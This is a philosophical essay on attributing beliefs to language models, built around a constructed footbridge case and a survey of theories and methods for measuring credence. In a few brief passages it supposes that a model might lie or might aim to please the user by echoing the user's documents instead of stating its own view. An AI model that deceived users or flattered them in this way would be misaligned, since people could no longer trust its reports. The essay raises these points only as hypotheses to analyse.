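# Attributing beliefs to language models from what they say in long conversations

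## The question and a running example

To attribute a belief is to say what someone takes to be true, for example that Maria thinks the shop is shut or that a government believes its neighbour is arming. People now attribute beliefs to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who has spent an hour discussing a contract with a chatbot might say that it believes the contract is void, and may well act accordingly. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a spectrum of views, from the view that all talk of a model's beliefs is a category error to the view that we are as justified in our everyday attributions of belief to models as in those to people.

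Long conversations add another difficulty, because a model answers from whatever text is in its context, and that may include hundreds of pages that someone else wrote, some of them wrong. If an answer relies on one of the wrong claims, does the model believe the claim, or is it only working with what the user supplied? And what can a bystander truthfully say about the model?

### How a language model produces an answer

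A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which training sets. The network does not operate on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

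P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. Many systems pick partly at random, favoring more likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers.

For example, after the words "The timber deck will", a network might give "rot" a probability of 0.55, "need" 0.2 and "warp" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If a document fifty pages earlier had "steel" in place of "timber", these probabilities could be quite different. Attention, the part of the network that makes this possible, updates the internal representation of each token with information from other tokens in the text, weighted by relevance.

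Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across trillions of words of text and code. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers adapt it using sample conversations and human rankings that favour its helpful and honest answers.

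A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, shows how software builds this sequence, marking who is speaking and adding a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. This format matters for attributing beliefs because the model's earlier answers return to it as input, in the same sequence as the user's messages. Programmers can also write the opening words of an assistant turn and let the model continue, so text labeled as the assistant's may not have come from the model.

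The *context* is all the text available to a language model when it answers. *Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, lists what the context includes: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), documents, images, the results of any software tools, every earlier message, and the new answer so far, including any preliminary reasoning. The user may never see some of this. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes an early use of hidden text, in which a preamble introduced a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent, and the user's question was placed after it. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and several of its current models accept a million tokens.

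None of this changes the model's weights. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) observe that the major platforms run their models without updating weights for individual users. Whatever a model "learns" from a user on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless it is still in the context, perhaps as a summary. Summaries lose a lot of information. In ten simulated software projects, Dennis and colleagues asked a small open model about facts from earlier in the work. It answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context, but only 43.2% after one round in which software compressed the conversation to a sixth of its length and added new work. The drop reflects both the compression and the dilution by new material, and a larger model might do better.

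Researchers are working on exceptions. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) develops test-time training, in which the model keeps training as it reads. It predicts each token of the context and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Google researchers have published a method with a "sleep" phase that would periodically move what a model picked up in use into its long-term weights, though Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats its arrival in products as uncertain. With either method, a false claim in a user's document could change the weights, whereas in an ordinary deployed assistant the claim stays in the context.

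### The footbridge

The following example is constructed. No real bridge or model stands behind it.

A council officer starts a conversation with a chatbot by pasting in a dossier of about a hundred pages on a footbridge, containing inspection notes, letters, drawings and a schedule of materials. The deck is steel, but the schedule lists it as untreated timber. The officer does not notice the mistake, and nobody asks what the deck is made of. They discuss railings, drainage, a grant application and the wording of a sign. The whole dossier stays in the context, unsummarised. Eighty turns later the officer asks about the timing of the works, and the model answers, "The timber deck will rot, so the bridge should close before winter."

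Three contents are in play, a *content* being what someone believes or says, as opposed to the words they use for it.

- **T**: the deck is timber (of the untreated kind listed in the dossier).
- **R**: untreated timber decks rot by winter.
- **C**: the bridge should close before winter.

C is the answer's main point. The phrase "the timber deck" assumes T. R is never stated, but the word "so" makes sense only if R, or something like it, is assumed. T and R are both *background assumptions*, claims that an answer relies on but is not about. T came from the dossier. R is not in the dossier, so if the model uses it, it probably comes from training. The example does not depend on whether R is true.

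### Three questions about one answer

The example raises three different questions that are easy to mistake for one. The first is what state the model is in, which covers its weights, context, internal activity, and what it would output if the officer asked something else. The second is which of T, R and C the model believes. The third is which sentences reporting its beliefs are true. Answering one of these questions, however well, does not answer the others.

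An engineer who knew the state completely, down to each number the network computes on its way to the word "rot", could still be unsure whether the model believes T. Shanahan thinks the mechanism counts against belief because a bare model predicts sequences, and a sequence that happens to state a proposition is not special to it in the way it is to us. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which they call the redescription fallacy, that predicting tokens is all a model does because pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. Anyone who infers this overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system came to do. Their warning seems right, and it rules out one quick argument from mechanism to "no beliefs". It does not answer Shanahan's other reason, that a bare model has no access to a world against which to check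 its words. The engineer and a colleague could agree on every number and still disagree about whether belief requires such access, and they would need a theory of belief to resolve that disagreement.

Knowing what the model believes would not reveal its state either. It may believe T because one line of the schedule is in its context, or because the council published the faulty dossier years ago and the text was included in the training data. A list of the model's beliefs would include T in both cases, but in a new conversation the belief would disappear in the first case and remain in the second.

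A belief report can also sound acceptable without matching the model's mental state. Suppose two engineers are talking after the conversation has ended. Both know of a second footbridge, at Mill Lane, which has an untreated timber deck and has never appeared in the model's context or training. One tells the other, "The model thinks the Mill Lane deck will rot by winter." If the model believes R, the remark sounds acceptable, although the model has no information that the Mill Lane bridge exists. In *Revisionist reporting*, Blumberg and Lederman (2020) study reports of this form about human believers. They adopt the starting hypothesis that such reports can be true, without arguing for it directly, and leave open that the reports are false but acceptable for some other reason. On their account, the relation that "believe" expresses in a given conversation may differ from the mental relation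 that interests philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists.

If they are right, we cannot infer from the engineer's true report that the model has a view about Mill Lane. Nor could we work out which reports are true from a complete inventory of the model's beliefs, because we would also need facts about the *reporting situation*, the conversation in which somebody says what the model believes, including what its speakers know and take for granted. The officer's own bridge raises a different problem. An engineer who knows that the deck is steel will hesitate to say "The model believes that the timber deck will rot", since the phrase "the timber deck" seems to commit her to the mistake. Her hesitation is a reaction to the sentence's wording and may not be evidence about what the model believes.

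### Contents as sets of possible worlds

A model of contents helps us say exactly what follows from believing T or R. On a standard model, the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. So T is the set of worlds where the deck is timber, and "T and R" is the set of worlds in both T and R. Blumberg and Lederman adopt this model for convenience but call it controversial. One objection is that it cannot distinguish contents that are true in exactly the same worlds. The finer-grained theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) are meant to do so.

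The rule for belief comes from the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) identifies his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the founding text of the field. His idea was that an attitude such as belief divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. Hence the rule:

*S* believes *p* if and only if *p* is true in every world compatible with what *S* believes.

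*B* is the set of worlds compatible with what *S* believes. *S* believes *p* exactly when every world in *B* is also in *p* (*B* ⊆ *p*). The larger *B* is, the fewer beliefs *S* has. If *S* has no idea what the deck is made of, *B* includes worlds where it is timber and worlds where it is steel, so *S* believes neither that it is timber nor that it is steel.

Given *B*, we can use Hintikka's rule to work out what the model believes, but the rule doesn't explain why anyone believes anything. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who also translates belief statements into talk of worlds, remarks that it would be crazy to think that other worlds ultimately make a person believe something in this one. He looks for the grounds of belief in the functional role of the believer's state. So someone can apply the rule to the footbridge and leave the question about the model's state open.

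If we ignore everything except T and R, there are four kinds of world.

| World | The deck | Untreated timber decks | T | R | T and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | timber | rot by winter | true | true | true |
| *w*2 | timber | last longer | true | false | false |
| *w*3 | steel | rot by winter | false | true | false |
| *w*4 | steel | last longer | false | false | false |

Suppose the model believes "T and R". By the rule, "T and R" is true in every world in *B*. It is true only in *w*1, so *B* contains only *w*1. T is also true in *w*1, so by the same rule the model believes T. In general, anyone who believes a conjunction believes each half of it, because the worlds where both halves are true are always among the worlds where each half is true. The actual deck is steel, so the actual world is *w*3 or *w*4, and a model that believes "T and R" has ruled out both.

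The step does not run the other way. A model with *w*1 and *w*3 in *B* believes R and has no opinion about T. Believing C does not bring T along either, since a bridge might need to close because its foundations are failing. (C contains a "should", which the table leaves out; for present purposes it is true in the worlds where the safety rules call for closure.)

The officer's colleague, who knows the deck is steel, would like to credit the model with its reasoning about rot and leave out its error about the deck, as many people would. But if T is part of the content of "the timber deck will rot", she cannot do this under Hintikka's rule, because anyone who believes the whole content also believes T. She could attribute only R, which is compatible with a steel deck, but R is a generalisation about untreated timber and contains nothing about this bridge.

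## What makes a model's outputs evidence of belief

We can use Hintikka's rule to work out what follows from a set of beliefs, but we have to identify the beliefs first. The officer has only a transcript, which ends with "The timber deck will rot, so the bridge should close before winter". A tape recorder could play that sentence without believing it. Whether the transcript is evidence of belief depends partly on what belief is, and philosophers who disagree about that also disagree about where to look for evidence.

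### Belief as what predicts behaviour

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its behaviour well enough on the hypothesis that it is rational. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Applied to language models, it yields a short argument:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its behaviour well enough on the hypothesis that it is rational.
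2. Beliefs and desires predict the behaviour of some language models well enough on that hypothesis.
3. So some language models have beliefs and desires.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationists should accept premise 2. They find interpretationism attractive but note that many philosophers reject it.

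They break "well enough" down into accuracy, power and tractability. An attribution is powerful if it yields predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and tractable if the predictions are easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because nobody can tell when the apple has the desire except by watching it fall. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person, by contrast, lets us predict that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. A physicist's description of her atoms would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to decide whether to make her more coffee.

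An attribution of belief can also be wrong even when the person making it finds it compelling. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it had thoughts. But treating it as a lookup table predicts its blunders better than attributing thoughts to it does, so an interpretationist will say that it has no beliefs.

Language models do better by these criteria. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to list Lu's features, it may answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the training data and billions of weights. A much simpler explanation is that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors, and this predicts much of the same behaviour. Even if the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at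 Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would fail, and if its answers about everything were like that, it would have no beliefs at all. But a model can make occasional errors and still have beliefs, just as people can despite slips of the tongue.

Lederman and Mahowald do not expect better tools for looking inside models to undermine the case for attributing beliefs to them, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack beliefs. They are probably right, but a simple and accurate rival explanation would weaken the case, because whether beliefs explain a model's outputs well enough depends partly on the competing explanations, as with ELIZA.

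The evidence for premise 2 has grown since they wrote. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point to coding agents. These are language models with access to software tools, and they break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains a bug and wanting to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open, because the user supplies the agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and the agent's apparent aims may be a patchwork produced by training and instructions.

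They take the threat of instability most seriously. If a small change of wording produces a very different answer, it is hard to see the answers as serving one set of aims. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of who the believer is. Or perhaps a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the differences. In that case, the model can have beliefs, but its answers are a poor guide to them.

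For the footbridge, an interpretationist would ask what each attribution predicts. If the model believes T, it should say that a magnet will not stick to the deck. If it believes R, it should give a similar warning about any other untreated timber deck. If it believes C, any closure notice it drafts should have a date before winter. The officer has not asked for any of these responses. One answer is slight evidence for all three beliefs, and statistical tests of predictability need many more answers.

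### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald give another argument for attributing beliefs and desires to models. It starts from a rival view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. On this view, the model transmits what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can answer the obvious objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because a causal chain leads back to an author who meant him, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. A model's words can inherit their meaning from its training text in the same way. New sentences can also be meaningful if the model's output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. It seems to, since a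 model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So "The timber deck will rot" could be meaningful even if the model believes nothing.

New names are harder for the bibliotechnist to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so the model could not have inherited this reference from earlier use. On a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone or something, which a model could do if it had intentions.

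There are objections to saying that a human being supplied the intention instead. The people who rated the model's answers in training might have done so, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without such training could do the task too. The developers' intentions are no better an explanation, since one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names. The user doesn't seem necessary either, since a random process could have produced the same prompt by chance.

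They think the bibliotechnist's best hope is to appeal to the reader, and they discuss an earlier theory by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever on which a text's meaning depends on what an interpreter could learn from it. Their counterexample is a frog that evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before it rains. A listener could learn from the croak that rain is coming, but the frog has not used an English word.

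How much this adds to the case for belief depends on whether "Marion Starlight" really refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that it doesn't, though that view treats an apparently meaningful name as meaningless. The example is direct evidence only of intentions, although interpretationists attribute intentions and beliefs together. In the footbridge case, it bears on whether the model has beliefs at all but gives no reason to think that T is one of them.

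### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks that a believer's internal machinery matters only for what it enables, but he requires more than predictable behaviour for belief. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to call them hideous, refuse to wear them, feel revulsion on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On this view, belief resembles a personality trait. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in having a pattern of dispositions, not in having the brain that produces them.

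Because conscious experiences are part of the pattern, a system without any could be at best an in-between case of a believer. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore introduces *belief\**, pronounced with or without the asterisk, which drops the experiences and keeps the rest. A language model has the belief\* that P if, roughly:

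- it consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks directly;
- it often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
- it commonly draws the obvious consequences of P together with its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is writing;
- all this is fairly stable until it receives new evidence against P.

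In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that models often failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that it was cobalt. He thought that models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These models are old, so the results are little evidence about current ones. The conditions are still usable. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves them vague, so that we attribute a belief\* when doing so is good enough for our purpose.

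By this standard, the evidence differs between T, R and C. The model stated C when the officer asked about the timing of the works, which meets the first condition. It stated T in an answer about something else, which meets the second. It has not stated R, and the only evidence is an inference it made that would make sense if it were drawing on R. The last condition needs care when applied to T. If the officer wrote, "Sorry, the deck is actually steel", and the model dropped T, this would not show that it had lacked the belief\*, because people also give up beliefs when they learn that they were wrong.

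David Chalmers has a similar notion, *quasi-belief*, a state attributed on the basis of behaviour that may or may not be a real belief. If the model behaves as it would if it believed T, we can say that it quasi-believes T and use this to predict what it will write about magnets or wood preservative. Interpretationists will think "quasi" is unnecessary, because on their view belief requires nothing more. Schwitzgebel would want to know whether the model has experiences, and others would want to examine its internal workings. All of them can accept that the model quasi-believes T while disagreeing about whether it really believes T.

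Calling a model's state a quasi-belief does not settle what its content is. If the transcript fits both "the deck is timber" and "the dossier lists the deck as timber", either could be the quasi-belief.

### Belief as an inner representation

*Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes T only if it has an internal state that represents the deck as timber and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. A system without such a state would not believe T, even if it behaved exactly as a believer would. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the representations work as beliefs.

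One main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. They then trained *probes*, small separate programs that use the numbers inside the network to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played well after one of the four possible opening moves, although the researchers had left all games with that opening out of its training. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised games.

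A successful probe shows that a network carries some information, but the network might never use it. Researchers therefore also alter the network's internal state and check whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which it does. They also cite contrary evidence, including an analysis according to which Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules.

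Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy**: it should mostly be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence**: the model should not, for example, represent both a claim and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity**: the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading its beliefs about bridges also works for tax law.
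- **Use**: the representation should influence what the model outputs.

They found the existing evidence that models have such representations inconclusive.

A model can have a false belief about one deck and still be accurate, because accuracy concerns its record as a whole. The difficulty with T is determining what the representation is about. Suppose a probe outputs "timber" whenever the model processes the officer's question. The model may be representing the deck as timber, or it may be representing the schedule as listing timber. The probe's output would be the same in both cases as long as nothing in the conversation casts doubt on the schedule. To distinguish them, researchers could give the model dossiers that contain a wrong entry and a correction, and check whether the probe's output matches the entry or the correction.

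T and R would also be in different places. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting representations, stored in the weights, from passing ones, which occur in the network's activity as it responds to a prompt. If R came from training, it would be stored in the weights and might become active when the officer asks about the works. T came from the dossier, so it would exist only in the passing activity. C may not exist in either form until the model starts working out its answer, so an investigator who looked for it at turn 79 might find nothing.

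In principle the representationalist has an advantage here, because researchers can inspect every number in a model but can't do the same with a brain. But the officer has only the transcript. For the representationalist, the transcript is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how reliably such sentences come from the right kind of representation.

### Is "believes" the right word?

Shanahan tolerates "believes" as a convenient way of talking, but his point about access to a world would make him cautious about all these attributions, at least for a bare model. Grace Helton's account of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, suggests a related argument. On her view, you believe something only if you ought to give it up given strong evidence against it, and you ought to only if you can. Since a deployed model's weights do not change, it might seem unable to revise anything.

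But a model can revise its answers without changing its weights, because new text in the context affects its outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein make this reply to the argument from Helton. They add that people forget some beliefs too, so the loss of these revisions at the end of a conversation is no special reason to deny that they were changes of belief. As for access to the world, many current systems take images as input, and a coding agent can run tests to check whether its code works. The model in the footbridge example can't inspect the deck, but we readily attribute beliefs to an engineer who works from the same dossier in another city and can't inspect it either. Shanahan's caution is therefore more persuasive about a bare text predictor than about the assistants people use.

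Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. If they are right, the model's sentence about the deck has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means one. Even so, what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". They extend this to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of letters could have meant something else and a speaker has to be using one set of conventions among many. "Deck" can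 mean part of a bridge, part of a ship or a pack of cards. The dossier makes it obvious how the officer should understand the word, but on their view that doesn't show that the model's word has that meaning.

They defend the second premise partly by describing how models process text. Software turns "bat" into the same numerical code whichever meaning is intended, and training rewards models for predicting tokens. They conclude that any beliefs a model had would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

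The point about numerical codes is weaker than it looks, because only a token's initial code is the same in every context. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that after attention, "bat" near "cave" can have a different internal representation from "bat" near "cricket". Lederman and Mahowald make the point more generally with the example of a photocopier, which responds to ink, although the meaning of the copy depends on the machine reliably reproducing words. Both observations show that we can't rule out intentions just by describing the first steps of a model's processing, though neither proves that the model has them.

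Interpretationists will reject the second premise anyway. They think a model has an intention if attributing one predicts its behaviour well enough, and "it believes that the deck is timber" is much more useful for predicting a draft closure notice than a long list of facts about tokens. This won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that an intention requires the right connections between concepts and behaviour. The two sides disagree about what an intention is, so more transcripts would not settle the dispute.

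Other philosophers reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano just by picking up the name from a community that uses it for him, even if everything she believes about him is false. They argue that models may pick up names this way too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the speaker must at least intend to keep the name's existing reference. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, which does not preserve the old reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives up the link to human chains of communication but still argues that a model's outputs can have meanings and truth-values.

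Showing that a model's outputs are meaningful would not establish that it has beliefs. If its words can inherit meaning as a photocopy's do, it could produce meaningful text without believing anything. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing French still has plenty of beliefs, whether or not we count those sentences as meaningful.

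Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the debate starts in the wrong place and should begin with what anyone can observe. Their example is that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them that it is Paris. They then add plausible links: anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Further links lead to actions, intentions and goals, and they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They do not rely on interpretationism or any other theory of mind.

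They also identify two mistakes in sceptical arguments. One is inferring "it *just* predicts text" from "it predicts text", which resembles Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. The other is treating bad performance as a sign that there is no mind. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes from this that they have no thoughts.

Both points seem right, and they undermine much casual scepticism. The starting observation is more contentious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not grant that ChatGPT tells anyone anything, since on their view its words have no literal meaning. Cappelen and Dever defend the observation and argue that such descriptions are neither loose talk nor pretence. But the observation alone does not answer someone who argues that a particular ingredient is missing. T also poses a special problem. Because T is false, the model can't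 know it, so its belief in T can't be inferred from knowledge. Cappelen and Dever would have to support that belief in some other way, perhaps from the fact that the model relied on T in giving advice.

### Why one answer fits many beliefs

Even if models have beliefs and their words have their ordinary meanings, a single answer is compatible with many beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein quote two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that show why. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so an action is evidence about a combination of belief and desire, and the same action fits a different belief if we also attribute a suitably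 different desire.

Take only the advice that the bridge should close. Let *p* be the model's probability that the deck will fail this winter, *L* the weight it gives to the harm of a failure, and *k* the weight it gives to the inconvenience of closing. If it advises whatever has the lower expected cost, it recommends closure exactly when

*p* × *L* > *k*.

Let *k* be 5. In the first combination, the model is confident that the deck will fail and moderately concerned about accidents (*p* = 0.9, *L* = 10). The expected harm is 9, which exceeds *k*, so it recommends closure. In the second, the model thinks the deck will probably be fine but is extremely averse to accidents (*p* = 0.2, *L* = 100). The expected harm is 20, so it also recommends closure, even though only the first model believes that the deck will fail.

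Another question about closing the bridge may distinguish the two models. If the only detour is long and dangerous, so that *k* rises to 12, the first model will advise keeping the bridge open and the second will still advise closing it. But from this we learn only about the product of *p* and *L*. To learn about *p* itself, we have to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the harm, such as how likely the deck is to fail, and assume that the model aims to answer it accurately.

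The actual answer includes "the timber deck will rot", which fits the second combination badly if the model aims to say what it believes. But a model that had learned from its training data that this deck is steel would write the same sentence, without believing T, if it aimed to agree with the officer's papers. Asking whether the contractor should bring wood preservative would not distinguish this model from one that believes T, since both would say yes. A better test would be for the officer to say that the schedule may be wrong and ask what other records show. A model that believes T would have no reason to suggest steel, while one that aims to agree with the officer would no longer have a reason to avoid mentioning it.

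An interpretationist can dismiss a belief attribution without claiming that it is inconsistent with the transcript, so interpretationism is not empty even though strange enough beliefs will make sense of any behaviour. Suppose we say that the model believes the deck will turn to glass in December and wants to protect the glass, and that it mentions rot because it believes nobody will listen to a warning about glass. This fits the answer, but we can't use it to predict anything in the eighty turns on railings, drainage and grant applications, and we would have to add another strange belief or desire whenever the model said something sensible about winter maintenance. In Lederman and Mahowald's terms, the attribution has little power, like the apple's desire to fall, and unlike that desire it is also hard to use.

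The model that follows the officer's papers is harder to dismiss. Wanting to please the user is an ordinary aim, and Goldstein and Levinstein take it seriously as an explanation of why models answer differently in different conversations. Attributing this aim to the model is about as easy as attributing a belief in T, and so far both attributions predict the officer's transcript equally well.

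## Measuring a belief from many answers

The officer has one answer about closing the bridge, and several combinations of belief and aim could explain it. A researcher who can run the same language model can collect more answers by loading the same dossier repeatedly and asking about the closure in a different way each time, for example as a yes-or-no question, a request for a percentage, or a bet. She can then try to estimate the model's *credence* in C, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

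### Yes divided by yes plus no

The simplest estimate needs only one question. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, proposed asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and reading off the probabilities that the network computes for the next token. Suppose the question is whether the bridge should close before winter, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2. Then

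credence in C = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The 0.6 by itself would be too low. The remaining 0.2 belongs to other openings, and some of them, such as "sure" or "indeed", also agree. Others avoid the question, for example by saying that an AI can't comment on such matters, which isn't a sign of disbelief. The full proposal therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing before dividing. Counting only "yes" and "no" is an approximation, and its accuracy will vary from model to model.

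Hofweber and colleagues claim to measure only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers to questions. They accept that the method fails for a model that can lie.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that the formula measures credence even in an honest model. One of their objections concerns words such as "probably" and "unlikely". In the example, the formula gives 0.75 whichever words receive the remaining 0.2 of the probability. But if all of it went to "probably" and we counted that as agreement, the credence would be 0.8, and if all of it went to "unlikely" and we counted that as disagreement, it would be 0.6. Counting "probably" as a full yes also seems wrong, since the word expresses only moderate confidence. We would then need to combine the probability of the word with the confidence it expresses, and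 there is no obvious way to do that.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately ignore words like "probably" and "quite sure" when they measure a model's credence, because they want to test whether the model's phrasing matches that credence. They couldn't test this if the phrasing had helped determine the credence. This is a good reason to ignore the extra emphasis in "I am quite sure that it should close". It is a less convincing reason to ignore a bare "probably", which may be the most accurate reply available to a model with a credence of 0.75.

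The estimate also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favors more likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, "yes" is three times as likely as "no" in the example. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio, so "yes" becomes nine times as likely and the formula gives 0.9. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, and the formula gives about 0.63. The estimate changes even though the network's weights stay the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developers trained the model, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice. But they see no positive argument that these probabilities would reliably reflect a model's credences, if it has any.

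When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the token after the question is the start of the reasoning. Researchers therefore have to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the reasoning, and the reasoning may differ each time.

### How wording and earlier text shift the answer

A model may give "yes" different probabilities after two questions that mean the same thing, such as "Should the bridge close before winter?" and "Is it true that the bridge should close before winter?" The yes-or-no format also distorts answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing a neutral choice between options A and B with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers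 equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Those models are at least a generation old, but newer ones have the same leaning. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models about short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. They asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as whether what Finn did was wrong and whether it was right. In every language, every model leaned towards "no" on plain questions.

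With both wordings we can separate the judgment from the leaning. Suppose that, among clear answers, the model says "yes" 75% of the time when we ask whether the bridge should close, and "yes" only 3% of the time when we ask whether it should stay open. The first wording favors closure 75% of the time and the second 97%. The judgment is the average of the two:

(0.75 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.86.

The leaning is half the difference:

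(0.75 − 0.97) / 2 = −0.11.

The percentages here are invented, but −0.11 is the average leaning that Huang and colleagues found. Anyone who asked only the first question would have underestimated the model's support for closure by eleven points.

Yes-or-no answers are harder to interpret when the question is negative. If the officer asks "Shouldn't the bridge close before winter?", a "yes" could mean that it should or that it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues classified each reply in two ways, applying a fixed rule to the opening word and having another language model read the whole sentence. The two methods gave different results for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Based on the whole sentence, models judged the stories in nearly the same way whether they had to begin with "yes" or "no" or could answer freely, so the opening word changed more than the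 judgment did.

Text from earlier in the conversation can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites 2021 work in which models given a few worked examples favored the answer that appeared most often or last in those examples. If the model answered "no" to the officer's last five questions about railings, its answer about closure might also shift towards "no", even though the railings have no bearing on closure.

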